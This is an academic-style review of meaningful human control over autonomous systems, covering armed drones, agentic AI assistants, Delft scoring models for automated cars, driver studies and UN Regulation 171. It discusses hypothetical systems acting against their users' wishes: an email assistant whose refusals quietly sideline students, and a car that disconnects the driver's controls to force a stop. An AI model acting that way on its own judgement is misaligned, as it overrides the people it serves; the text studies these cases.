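Suppose the operator of an armed drone watches a screen and can stop any attack. The software identifies fighters by the long objects they carry, so it marks a farmer with a spade as a fighter. The programmers know about this flaw but assume that the operator will catch such errors. The operator knows that he will be blamed for a wrongful attack, but he has been trained to trust the software, and the screen shows him only a marked figure. The drone fails tracking because it responds to the shape of an object rather than to whether the person is fighting, and the operator cannot correct for this. It fails tracing because neither he nor the programmers both understand the software's flaw and recognise their own responsibility for its effects.

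An override can still help, because the system includes its operators, and a well-informed supervisor can respond to reasons that the software misses. Removing the override takes away one way to make the machine respond to new reasons. The battery meets the tracking condition only because few relevant reasons could arise overnight that its sensors would miss. Even a ceasefire would be no reason to let a rocket land. But it would be an excellent reason to call off drones that hunt vehicles, and drones that nobody could reach would not respond to it.

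Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the two conditions necessary, which leaves room for more. But they also discuss systems that meet both as if they were under control, and suggest in a note that some defence systems may be both fully autonomous and under meaningful human control. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the conditions to scientific research, treats the two together as sufficient, provided they hold for some of the many people involved.

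This separates the account from versions that require a power to intervene, such as ICRAC's, and from the supervisory definition that Hepworth and colleagues criticised. Liu and Xu nonetheless attribute to the two philosophers the principle that humans must have the final say over an autonomous weapon's lethal choices. The 2018 paper quotes a similar principle from the weapons debate, but its own conditions do not require a final say, and the case of the flawed drone's operator shows that having one is not enough.

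Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did not endorse the autonomous weapons of their day. Peter Asaro, a critic of such weapons, had insisted that a human make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Roorda thought that commanders could keep control through NATO's targeting procedures even if no human took part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with Roorda that control does not require a human to be close to the attack in space or time, but they doubted his assumption that existing procedures would be enough for future weapons. A general would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon could comply with the law in that particular place, how much supervision it needed and whether an enemy could take it over, and requiring these judgements does not ensure that the general can make them. They also agreed with the critics that the robots of the time could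 not track the reasoning that the law of war requires. A robot that started attacks by itself in an unstructured environment would therefore not be under meaningful human control.

Wood (2025) has since defended a position close to Roorda's. He argues that armed forces can permissibly use weapons that nobody supervises after activation, and keep clear lines of responsibility, if they set operating limits and targeting parameters beforehand. He distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which a person offloads it, and claims that people can control the first kind. Preset limits can considerably improve both tracking and tracing, but the weapon still has to respond to whatever matters within those limits, and a perimeter, for example, does not help a drone distinguish a spade from a rifle.

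### Veluwenkamp's two criticisms

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) takes up two points that the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp raised about tracking. The first is that "reasons" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, roughly a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting, whether or not the person knows it. Someone who takes an umbrella because they wrongly believe it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Several papers on meaningful human control had described the reasons a machine should track as intentions, plans or goals, which suggests motivating reasons.

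Veluwenkamp argues that the account needs normative reasons because guidance control requires them. A drug addict with an irresistible craving has a strong motivating reason to take the drug and acts on it. She lacks control because she cannot respond to the facts that count against taking it, such as what the drug is doing to her life. If responding to motivating reasons were enough, she would be fully in control.

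The ambiguity changes the verdict in one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own cases, in which a commander uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot comply with the law of war. They hold that the weapon satisfies tracking because it responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are wrong, and they accept that meaningful human control is no safeguard against evil controllers. On the normative interpretation, the weapon seems to fail tracking because it does not respond to the facts that count against the attack. That result is also awkward, since the commander is plainly responsible. A defender of the normative interpretation could count her deliberation as part of the system. She was able to recognise the law and leave the weapon unused, so the whole system could respond to good reasons even though it did not this time. This repair seems reasonable, and it is closer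 to Fischer's theory, which has to be able to hold wicked people responsible.

The second criticism starts from the question of whether normative reasons belong to particular people. If I should visit my mother because she is my mother, the reason is agent-relative, since it applies to me in a way that it does not apply to you. If I should visit her because the visit would produce happiness, the reason is agent-neutral, since anyone who could produce that happiness has the same reason. According to classical utilitarianism, everyone should do whatever produces the most happiness, so all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

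Veluwenkamp argues as follows:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking is supposed to play an important part in this, because the people whose reasons the system tracks are the people in control.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, no set of reasons belongs to the operator and not to the designer, so tracking cannot pick out either of them.

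The account is therefore incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral. A car that brakes for a child illustrates the third step. The child's safety is a reason for the driver, the engineer and the regulator alike, so the car's response to it does not show which of them is in control.

Veluwenkamp offers defenders of the account three responses. They can deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but they would then have to reject many versions of consequentialism, which is a large commitment for a design method. They can return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody because they are mental states, but they would lose the support of theories like Fischer and Ravizza's. Or they can stop using tracking to assign responsibility. Tracking would then require only that the machine respond to the right reasons and facts, and tracing would identify the responsible people.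 Veluwenkamp finds the third response the most plausible.

It also changes the original account the least. The claim that tracking shows who is responsible comes mainly from later papers on driving. The 2018 paper left open whose reasons a system should track, and it already had a separate condition, tracing, for finding a responsible person. But tracing requires only "at least one" such person, so if an engineer, an officer and a minister all qualify, it does not settle how to divide the responsibility among them.

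### Replies and a newer objection

Baum and colleagues defend a version of the first way out. They write about agentic AI, meaning software that plans and carries out many steps by itself. Their example is an assistant that handles correspondence for a professor who heads a research group. It declines meetings one at a time, each for a good reason such as a full diary. Over a week, most of the people it turns away are students, because students tend to ask at short notice. No single refusal is wrong, but the pattern conflicts with the professor's commitment to mentoring. If she reviewed every message, she would lose the benefit of having an assistant. Baum and colleagues propose that she set out in advance the assistant's purposes, its limits, the considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a matter back to her. She would then inspect the results and revise these instructions.

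On their account, the reasons in such instructions come from her roles. She must keep unpublished work confidential as a member of her institution, and mentor these students as their supervisor. Even if confidentiality ultimately rests on reasons that everyone shares, it is in the instructions because of her position, so the reasons that the assistant tracks are hers. Baum and colleagues accept that this limits the account to cases where someone has such a role.

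The reply works well for an assistant with one principal but is less convincing for the car and the child. The engineer's duty is to design good brakes and the driver's is to stay alert, but both duties require the car to respond to the same child, so tracking that response still does not distinguish the engineer from the driver.

A Persian-language article, *هوش مصنوعی و کنترل معنادار بشری* ("Artificial intelligence and meaningful human control"), keeps agent-neutral reasons and returns to Fischer's idea of ownership. It argues that there is no responsibility gap if, at some point in the history leading to the machine's behaviour, an agent took responsibility for a mechanism that responds to such reasons. This is close to Veluwenkamp's preferred solution, because taking responsibility identifies the person, so the reasons do not have to. The condition is also stricter than the 2018 wording,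 under which being in a position to understand could be enough.

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) raises a different problem, that the relevant reasons may not settle what a system should do. Suppose software advises a hospital on which of two patients should get the last intensive-care bed. One has a better chance of survival and the other has more years to gain, and there may be no common measure that makes either choice better. Either recommendation would then fit the reasons, but something else, perhaps an arbitrary weight in the code, would decide between the patients.

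Kozlovski argues that such cases threaten both conditions. They threaten tracking because the software can respond correctly to every relevant reason and the outcome is still open. They presumably threaten tracing because a doctor may understand the software well and still find no human judgement behind the particular choice. The designers could have the software report a tie and leave the decision to the doctor. A human would then decide at the point of use, but for a reason unrelated to the machine's reliability. A hospital may have time for this, but a weapon or a car often will not, so somebody would have to decide in advance how it should choose when the reasons don't settle the matter, and accept responsibility for that rule.

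## Automated driving: models that score control over a car

Tracking and tracing do not by themselves give an engineer anything to measure. From 2017 to 2021, engineers, philosophers and psychologists at Delft University of Technology worked on turning them into a method for designing and evaluating automated cars. In an early step, *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) treats them as criteria that a car can meet to a greater or lesser extent, so that two designs can be compared by which leaves people in better control.

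### From driving tasks to a scale of reasons

They started from the traffic psychologist John Michon's 1985 model, which divides driving into three levels. At the strategic level, drivers decide where to go and how to get there. At the tactical level, they choose manoeuvres, such as overtaking a lorry. At the operational level, they steer, brake and accelerate. Each level constrains the one below it, so a plan to leave the motorway leads to a lane change, which leads to a turn of the wheel.

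Under a simple definition based on the model, a person controls a car to the extent that it responds to their plans, manoeuvres or operations. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this definition is too weak. Somebody who typed in a destination and fell asleep would be in control, because the car would be carrying out their plan. Software that steers would be in control in the same way as a human, although nobody can hold software responsible for a crash. The model also covers only the driver, even though the people who write traffic law or program the car affect what it does.

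Mecacci and Santoni de Sio turned to the philosophy of action to include those people. Donald Davidson had observed that one act can have many correct explanations, nested inside each other. A driver may steer right to leave the motorway, to get home, to go to bed early and to do well at work the next day. Michael Bratman had distinguished proximal intentions, about what someone is doing now, from distal intentions, which belong to longer plans. Joseph Raz had included rules and norms among the reasons for action.

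The proximity scale puts all these reasons in one order, according to how closely they influence a system's behaviour. More distal reasons usually lie further back in time and are more complex, because they affect the behaviour only through simpler reasons closer to it. Only the order counts. A vehicle on Mars might respond about 14 minutes late to its operator's wish to steer round a crater, but that wish would still be the most proximal reason. For a driver who overtakes a cyclist on the way home, the scale might look like this:

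| Position | Reason | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Most distal | Traffic should not kill people | Society |
| | Cars must keep to 30 km/h on this street | The regulator |
| | The car should leave a wide gap beside cyclists | The designer |
| | Get home by seven | The driver, at the strategic level |
| | Pass the cyclist before the bend | The driver, at the tactical level |
| Most proximal | Steer left now | The driver, at the operational level |

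The same driver appears three times on the scale, so it ranks reasons and only loosely places people. In *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024) later added designers and policymakers explicitly, and they concede that some positions are open to discussion. They also extended the scale to vehicles and roads, because people build their reasons into both. For example, a designer's wish to protect cyclists can take effect through a software limit, and a road authority's through a painted lane, years after they made those decisions.

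### When reasons conflict

Putting reasons in order does not settle which of them a car should obey. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer two rules as an example of how a designer could use the scale:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if, and only if, it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that pass this test, respond to the most proximal.

They illustrate the rules with two invented drivers. Lucy distrusts her car's autopilot and drives home manually in thick fog. The car lets her because no more distal reason forbids it. Then she approaches a wreck she cannot see. Her intention to keep going straight conflicts with her plan to get home safely, so the car swerves round the wreck. If the government had banned manual driving as unsafe, the car would not have let her take the wheel.

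John reaches the same wreck with the car on autopilot. He knows he ought to stop and help, but he is tired and tries to accelerate away. The car ranks the legal duty to rescue above his plan to go home, so it disconnects the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help.

On this account, John's car may be under better human control than one that obeyed him, even though he has lost all power over it, because it responds to a reason that society has written into law. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not campaigning for such cars, and that different rules could give drivers more freedom.

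The rules also treat distance as if it were importance. Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, suggest that some societies might want to give more freedom to a driver rushing to an emergency room than to one who is late for work. Under the two rules, the speed limit would override both drivers' reasons unless the law contained an exception. If a city wants to protect cyclists and keep traffic moving, the rules do not help decide between these aims, because they are about equally distal. A designer would need a separate ranking by importance.

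Another objection is that no car understands reasons well enough to compare them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio answer that the car does not have to do this alone, because the system includes people and roads, and designers can build in a response beforehand. For example, a car can obey a speed limit without understanding why the limit exists.

### A crash in which the car obeyed its driver

The scale is more useful for finding out what went wrong in a real crash. In 2016 a Tesla Model S was driving on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, when its sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The car hit the lorry and the driver died. Tesla argued that he had not been monitoring the car properly.

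At the proximal end of the scale, the car tracked the driver's reasons well. It would have braked if he had pressed the pedal and turned if he had turned the wheel. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that this would be enough for an old-fashioned car, but this driver also had a more distal reason, to arrive safely. The car failed to respond to that reason twice, first when it did not detect that he was in no position to intervene, and then when it did not detect the lorry. A car designed differently could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane when he ignored its warnings.

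They conclude that more automation can mean more human control, as long as the added automation responds to the right reasons. Engineers therefore need to make the car recognise when a driver has stopped supervising.

### Breaking the conditions into parts

The proximity scale covers only tracking. Calvert and Mecacci later broke both conditions into parts that an engineer could work on separately, and drew them as two branching diagrams.

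The tracking diagram is divided into people and their reasons. The people range from the driver to society as a whole, and the reasons are arranged on the proximity scale. A driver's tactical reason might be to take the next exit, while regulations and the moral values behind them are at the distal end.

The diagram for tracing starts with two branches:

- **Knowledge and capacity.** Knowledge comes from training, which may be formal, like driving lessons, or informal, like reading the manual, and from experience of various traffic events. Capacity depends on the kind of task, from planning a route to movements that the driver makes without thinking.
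- **Moral awareness.** The person has to know the generally accepted values and understand their own role, including that they bear moral and legal responsibility for what the system does.

The tracing diagram is helpful as a checklist for drivers but fits other people less well. A software engineer learns about the car from tests and crash data rather than from lessons and a manual, as a driver does. Since tracing can lead to a designer as well as a driver, a full version would need separate branches for each profession.

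Calvert and Mecacci describe the degree of control as a ratio rather than a yes or no. They turn a small part of the taxonomy into equations for an automated car overtaking a cyclist on a city street, assuming normal weather and fixing many other conditions. They say a complete description is not feasible, since describing society's values alone would need extensive research and still capture only a small part of reality. A designer can therefore use the taxonomy to look for missing parts, but not to calculate an overall degree of control.

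### How the cascade produces a score

The Delft researchers did propose a total score for tracing. In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) describe a four-step "evaluation cascade" and credit it to Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*.

1. List every person or group who might have some control. For an ordinary automated car these could include the driver, the software developers and the authorities that license vehicles and drivers. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2021), in *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons*, go through lorry convoys person by person in a similar way.
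2. Give each of them a score on a six-point scale for four aspects: (A) how far they exert operational control, (B) how far they are involved, (C) how well they can understand and use the system, and (D) how well they can understand their moral responsibility for it.
3. For each aspect, keep only the highest score that anyone received.
4. Go through the aspects from A to D and carry the lowest of these scores forward. The figure after D is the score for tracing.

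The final score is the minimum of *H*(A), *H*(B), *H*(C) and *H*(D), where *H* is the highest score on an aspect. The order of the aspects does not affect the final score. It only shows where the score first drops, and so where a designer should look for the problem.

The 2016 crash can serve as an example. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe one way tracing can fail in this kind of car. The manufacturer knows the system's limits but shifts responsibility to drivers through its terms and conditions, while the driver accepts responsibility but badly overestimates what the car can do. The scores below are invented to match that description, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 6 (fully).

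| Aspect | Driver | Engineers | Licensing authority | Highest | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Operational control | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B. Involvement | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| C. Understanding and use of the system | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| D. Understanding of moral responsibility | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The car scores 4 out of 6 for tracing, which looks respectable for a car in which tracing has failed.

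### Which weak links the score hides

The cascade prevents an average from hiding a weak aspect. Suppose that nobody in the example scored more than 2 for moral responsibility. The average of the four highest scores would still be just over 4, but the cascade would give 2. This is sensible, because technical knowledge can't make up for nobody feeling answerable.

The cascade can, however, hide a person's low scores, because it keeps only the highest score for each aspect. It combines the engineers' knowledge with the driver's sense of responsibility as if one person had both, although tracing requires the two kinds of understanding to come together in one person. Santoni de Sio and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that if one agent performs perfectly on an aspect, control may already be guaranteed. That works for braking, since a car needs only one person who can stop it, but not for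 C and D, because an engineer's knowledge is of no use to a driver who never receives it.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, are a real example. Calvert and colleagues report that the pilots did not know a new automatic control system was on board. Somebody at the manufacturer presumably understood it, so a cascade that kept the highest score could have rated understanding of the system as good.

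A small change would fix this. The rule would first take the lower of each person's scores for C and D, and then use the highest of those results as the score for tracing. In the example, everybody gets 2, so the score falls from 4 to 2. This version can never give a higher score than the original, and the two agree when one person is strong on both aspects. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write that the same "(group of) persons" should have both kinds of understanding, but a defender of the original rule cannot count the driver and the engineers as one such group. That group is too wide, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the manufacturer and the driver as their example of tracing going wrong.

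The change also affects a manufacturer's incentives. Suppose good training raises the driver's understanding from 2 to 5. The cascade still gives a score of 4, because the engineers already had a 6, while the revised version's score rises from 2 to 4. A method meant to improve cars should reflect the training, which the Delft researchers themselves recommend.

Aspect A causes a different problem. In a driverless taxi, no human exerts operational control, so the highest human score for A would be 1 and the taxi could never score more than 1 overall, yet the theory is supposed to allow control without a human operator. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that there can be no control without vehicle operation, which might mean only that something has to operate the car, but they also take the highest score from the human agents. Anyone using the cascade has to decide whether the operator must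 be human before comparing a Level 2 car with a Level 4 taxi.

### Who gives the scores, and what they leave out

Santoni de Sio and colleagues expect policymakers and engineers to be the typical users, and they describe the scoring as subjective. They accept that notions like responsibility will always be partly qualitative, and present the cascade as a compressed first version that users can expand and refine. This is a fair defence of using the method to organise a discussion, but the method is a poor basis for approving cars. A manufacturer that had printed clear warnings might give drivers a 5 for understanding, while a driving examiner who had watched people ignore those warnings might give them a 2.

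The models also set no minimum acceptable score. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say the theory does not cover how much control a person needs to be a suitable target for moral responsibility. A score can therefore show that a new design is better than the old one, if the same people score both in the same way, but it can't show that either is good enough.

The four aspects also don't test whether the responsibility is fair. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) propose that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. A driver who knows that he will be blamed for any crash could score 6 for moral responsibility, even if he has only a second to react. The researcher M. C. Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs an impact. An evaluator could detect it by comparing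 each person's D score with what that person can do.

The final number covers only tracing. Calvert obscured this in 2025 by calling the number "a tangible score for the presence of MHC over system" (MHC is meaningful human control). If a Tesla engineer who knew every limit of the software and fully accepted responsibility for the drive were behind the wheel, the car might get the top score for tracing and still fail to detect a crossing lorry. Conversely, a car could follow the traffic rules and its owner's plans very well while its owner had no idea how it worked.

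Santoni de Sio and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the people who satisfy tracing are also the people whose reasons the system tracks. A taxi could therefore do well on tracing because its engineers understand it and accept responsibility for it, yet drive in a way that suits a company in a hurry but not the pedestrians around it. An evaluation needs to report tracing and tracking separately, without averaging them.

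In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) judged tracking by comparing what a car did with what its driver had wanted. In the propositions that accompany his Delft thesis, Suryana (2026) argues that designers need ways to identify the relevant people and quantify their reasons. He regards meaningful human control as a principle to guide design, not a state that a car finally reaches.

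### Raising control after the car is on the road

A score describes a car at one moment, but drivers gain experience and manufacturers change the software. Calvert, Johnsen and George's "operational process design" is a diagram of how control can improve over time. It shows an automated car, controlled by the driver and the driving software, surrounded by other traffic, the infrastructure, the car's designers, regulators and society.

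Designers must make the software's built-in reasons resemble human reasons as closely as possible and add a safety buffer. The chapter gives a formula for this, with *b* for the buffer, but reasons are not quantities that can be added. In practice, the buffer might be extra time for a driver to take over, or a request for the driver to confirm a manoeuvre.

Control then improves in two main ways. In "explicit distal updating", somebody at a distance deliberately changes the car or the driver, for example through a software update, a new regulation or a training course. In "implicit proximal updating", the driver or the software learns from events on the road, for example to keep farther back after nearly hitting a car that braked suddenly. Calvert and colleagues mention other combinations, such as a driver who sets a speed limiter, but leave them out because designers cannot rely on them.

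Their best example is Tesla's decision at the end of 2020 to let people play video games on the central screen while the car was moving. The company said that only passengers should play, but nothing stopped a driver from doing so. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation into more than half a million cars in late 2021, and within about a week Tesla locked the games while the car was in motion. Mercedes-Benz found that some of its cars could show television and internet programmes while moving, reported itself to NHTSA and recalled them.

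Both companies made an explicit distal update. The signal reached Mercedes-Benz's designers directly from the cars, but it reached Tesla's through the press and the regulator. Calvert and colleagues add that removing the games does not stop drivers' attention from drifting while they supervise.

The process is less convincing where it relies on learning in use, because experience can also teach a driver the wrong thing. The same chapter reports that in 2016 the safety drivers in Waymo's test cars had to take over about once every 5,000 miles. An ordinary driver whose car needed help that rarely might well learn that supervision was unnecessary. The driver's idea of the car would then become less accurate the more they drove, and the tracing score ought to fall.

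Software that learns has a similar weakness. Calvert and colleagues warn that it can meet its narrow technical goals, such as detecting objects accurately, while the car does something no human would want. They suggest building in a check against a basic set of human reasons. That would help tracking, but if a car keeps changing after it leaves the factory, its designers' knowledge goes out of date, and so does its score for tracing. Calvert and colleagues want regulators to require checks on human control for developments in automated cars. One way to do that would be to score a car again after every substantial update.

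## Automated driving: tests with drivers and the rules for vehicles

In the Delft scoring method, experts judge how well a driver understands and controls a car. Researchers at Delft have also studied drivers themselves, first by interviewing Tesla owners and later in a driving simulator.

### Tesla owners on when the car did what they wanted

For their 2024 paper, Suryana and colleagues reused interviews with 103 people who were testing Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta, a Level 2 system despite its name. The original interviewers had recruited them through social media and spoken to them over Zoom. A program searched the 99 usable transcripts for driving tasks, such as "brake", and checked the next 20 words for terms like "safe" or "rely". The researchers read the passages it found and judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted, which was their test of tracking. They considered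 only the driver's reasons for particular manoeuvres, not those of regulators or other road users.

Adding up their counts for each task gives the following totals. Some passages may be counted twice because the search word "comfort" stood for both safety and trust.

| Driving task | Passages where the car followed the driver's reasons | Passages where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping in lane | 20 | 3 |
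| Changing lane | 13 | 9 |
| Braking | 28 | 35 |
| Accelerating | 3 | 14 |

Drivers mostly liked the lane keeping, and one said it reduced their workload and made it easier to watch for hazards. Others complained that the car failed to match the speed of traffic when joining a highway, or braked too sharply for a pedestrian at a crossing.

In all 37 passages where drivers felt unsafe, the car had not followed their reasons. This agreement is limited evidence, because someone explaining why they felt unsafe will naturally describe something they didn't want the car to do.

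Drivers also felt safe in 13 passages where the car had not followed their reasons. One driver kept a foot on the accelerator so that he could override sudden braking. Another at first doubted that the car had chosen the faster lane, found that it had, and concluded after many such cases that it could not be coincidence. The first driver was compensating for the car's faults while the second was learning to defer to it, and a survey that measured only whether drivers felt safe would not distinguish these cases.

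The interviews are now mainly of historical interest. The participants had volunteered to test unfinished software, and nobody had asked them about meaningful human control.

### A simulated car that steers towards a motorcyclist

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, asked drivers about control and compared their answers with how they drove. The 24 participants, 13 men and 11 women aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at Delft. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and drove the same 1.4-kilometre stretch of rural two-lane road nine times. The car kept to 50 km/h and the drivers could not use the pedals. Other traffic moved at 40 km/h, so the drivers repeatedly had to pull into the oncoming lane to overtake.

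The first drive was manual. In the other eight, the car steered along a pre-recorded path that led into a motorcyclist, and it gave no warning. Participants knew that the system might cause a collision and that they had to intervene if it behaved unsafely. The set-up imitates a Level 2 car whose sensors miss something, as in the 2016 Tesla crash.

Each participant drove four times with each of two ways of combining human and automatic steering, in random order:

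- With haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the steering wheel at the same time. The driver feels where the car is heading through the wheel and can go along with it or push against it.
- With traded control, authority passes between them. When the driver turned the wheel with more than a slight force, the automation stopped steering altogether. It gradually resumed once the driver had eased off for more than a second.

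Both were simplified versions, without the warnings that a commercial system might give.

The simulator recorded how soon drivers reacted when the car veered towards the motorcyclist, how hard they turned the wheel, how much time remained before a collision, and how strongly driver and automation pushed against each other. It also counted takeovers and steering reversals, and measured how jerky the car's path was and how far it strayed from the recorded path.

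George and colleagues had predicted eight differences between the two modes, and the results supported four. With shared control, drivers reacted sooner, had more time left before a collision, needed a lower maximum force and took over more often. They found no evidence of a difference on the other four measures.

Two of the four results may partly reflect how the researchers defined the measures. They counted a reaction or takeover as starting when the driver's force on the wheel conflicted with the automation's under shared control, but when authority passed to the driver under traded control. Someone already holding the wheel firmly will oppose the automation almost as soon as it veers, perhaps before noticing the danger. The time left before a collision is better evidence because it was defined the same way in both modes, but it was statistically the weakest of the four results (p = 0.03).

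### What the drivers said about control

After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five came from the properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had proposed for systems under meaningful human control. These properties include compatible understanding between human and machine, enough ability and authority to control the outcome, and a link to a person aware of their responsibility. The other two statements covered safety and trust.

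| What the driver rated | Link with measured behaviour | Comparison of the two modes |
|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | Higher when the driver reacted later, the opposite of the prediction | Higher with shared control |
| The car understood my intentions | Higher when the steering forces conflicted less, as predicted | No clear difference |
| I understood the car's behaviour | No evidence for the predicted links | Higher with shared control |
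| The car and I worked towards the same goal | No evidence for the predicted links | Higher with shared control |
| I felt responsible | No evidence for the predicted links | Fairly high in both |
| I felt safe | Nothing predicted; possibly higher on smoother drives | Higher with shared control |
| I trusted the car | Nothing predicted; possibly higher when the car strayed further from its recorded path | Higher with shared control |

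The last column is exploratory because George and colleagues had not predicted how the ratings would differ between modes and did not correct for the number of comparisons.

Only one of the 15 predicted links between ratings and behaviour held. With that many tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance would produce at least one false positive more often than not. The link between steering conflict and feeling understood (p = 0.001) would remain significant after a strict correction for this, but the one between slow reactions and felt control (p = 0.014) would not. The second result is surprising and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

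The drivers' written comments help to explain the ratings. Drivers felt in control when they could always reach the wheel and override the car easily, and less so when the steering worked against them or control passed abruptly between them and the car. Both modes could weaken their sense of responsibility. With traded control, one driver felt less responsible after letting go of the wheel, and with shared control, another felt forced into certain moves. Two researchers sorted the comments into factors and at first agreed on only two-thirds of them, so the comments are more useful for suggesting explanations than for counting how many drivers held each view.

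### Where felt control and measured control part

When the analysis accounted for driving mode, drivers reported more control on the drives where they reacted later. Comparing the modes alone suggests the opposite relationship, because drivers felt more in control and reacted faster with shared control.

One possible explanation is complacency, in which a driver who feels in control relaxes and then reacts late. George and colleagues doubt this because shared control produced both faster reactions and a stronger feeling of control. But that result doesn't rule out complacency, because a steering system could make everybody quicker and more confident while people still reacted latest on the drives where they felt most confident. Their other explanation is that a late reaction needs a larger correction, which feels more like control. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, but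 under either one, a manufacturer that chose a design using drivers' ratings of how much control they felt could pick a car whose drivers intervene late.

The rating for "the car understood my intentions" has a different problem, because the simulated car followed a fixed path with fixed settings and did not adapt to anyone's intentions. Drivers felt understood when the wheel resisted them less. A company could therefore raise this rating by softening the steering, without making the car respond to any more human reasons. A driver's impression can't establish tracking, which depends on whether the car would behave differently if the reasons were different.

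Participants also felt responsible in both modes, although the car was programmed to fail. George and colleagues suggest that telling people they are responsible may be enough to make them accept responsibility, even if the system limits their ability to prevent a crash. A test of tracing that relied on drivers feeling responsible would therefore fail to detect Elish's "moral crumple zone", in which a driver takes the blame for a crash they could hardly have prevented.

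George and colleagues acknowledge that feeling in control does not prove that a system is under meaningful human control, and they present the experiment as preliminary evidence for their method. The participants were young, mostly academic and in no real danger, and the experiment covered only situations in which the car was wrong and the human was right. A test with a cyclist in the driver's blind spot would cover situations in which the car is right and the driver is wrong. They suggest that manufacturers could submit such experiments when they apply for vehicle approval. Vehicle regulators, however, have based their rules on other concepts.

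### The supervising driver under UN Regulation 171

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), governs the approval of Level 2 cars in countries that apply it. It calls their systems driver control assistance systems. The driver must watch the road and the system continuously and remains responsible for the car, whether the driver or the system starts a manoeuvre.

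The regulation places its detailed requirements on manufacturers. The driver must be able to override the system at any time with no more than 50 newtons of steering force. The system's actions, even when it fails, must remain "controllable" given how quickly a driver could react. Controllability measures how likely it is that harm can be avoided once something dangerous happens. It is narrower than meaningful human control but easier to test, because an engineer can make the steering fail on a track and see whether drivers recover.

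The car also has to check that the driver is still supervising. In the original 2024 text, the following limits apply above 10 km/h:

1. If the driver's hands have been off the wheel for 5 seconds, the car asks for them back. It may wait up to 5 seconds longer if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. Within another 10 seconds it must add a sound or vibration.
2. If the driver has looked away for 5 seconds, the car asks them to look back. It makes the warning stronger within 3 seconds, and within a further 5 seconds tells the driver to take over.
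3. If the driver still does not respond, the car must start bringing itself to a safe stop no later than 10 seconds after the first strengthened warning.

A driver could therefore look away for up to 18 seconds before the car has to begin its emergency stop. At 130 km/h, the car would travel 650 metres in that time. The limits are maximums, so a manufacturer can make the car react sooner.

The car can check only the driver's hands and eyes, and UNECE acknowledges in the regulation's introduction that the monitoring equipment cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged. The introduction also says that drivers will probably supervise less as the system gets better. The regulation still relies on the driver's continued involvement to compensate for traffic rules that the system cannot fully follow.

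### Less steering, the same responsibility

The 2024 text left room for later rules on hands-off driving and on manoeuvres that the system starts by itself. In January 2026, a UNECE working party endorsed rules for both. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), cars will be able to overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but not on other roads. In April, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the working party received a proposal to let cars travel at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel.

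The driver stays legally responsible for everything the car does. ETSC objects that people are bad at watching a capable machine for long periods and then intervening in a split second. A driver looking at the road may be thinking about something else. Europe also has no central agency that records and investigates crashes involving these systems.

The simulator study gives this objection modest support. Drivers kept a larger time margin when they steered together with the car than when control passed back and forth, and hands-off driving involves them even less. But neither mode represented a commercial system with warnings and eye tracking, so the study does not show that the new rules will cause more crashes.

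Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. The 2026 rules let the car do more of the driving but leave the driver's responsibility unchanged. The driver still has full authority to override the car, but has to notice the problem first.

### Who answers when nobody is driving

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not allow this middle position for cars it authorises as self-driving. To qualify, a car must be able to travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A Level 2 car does not meet this requirement, so its driver remains responsible.

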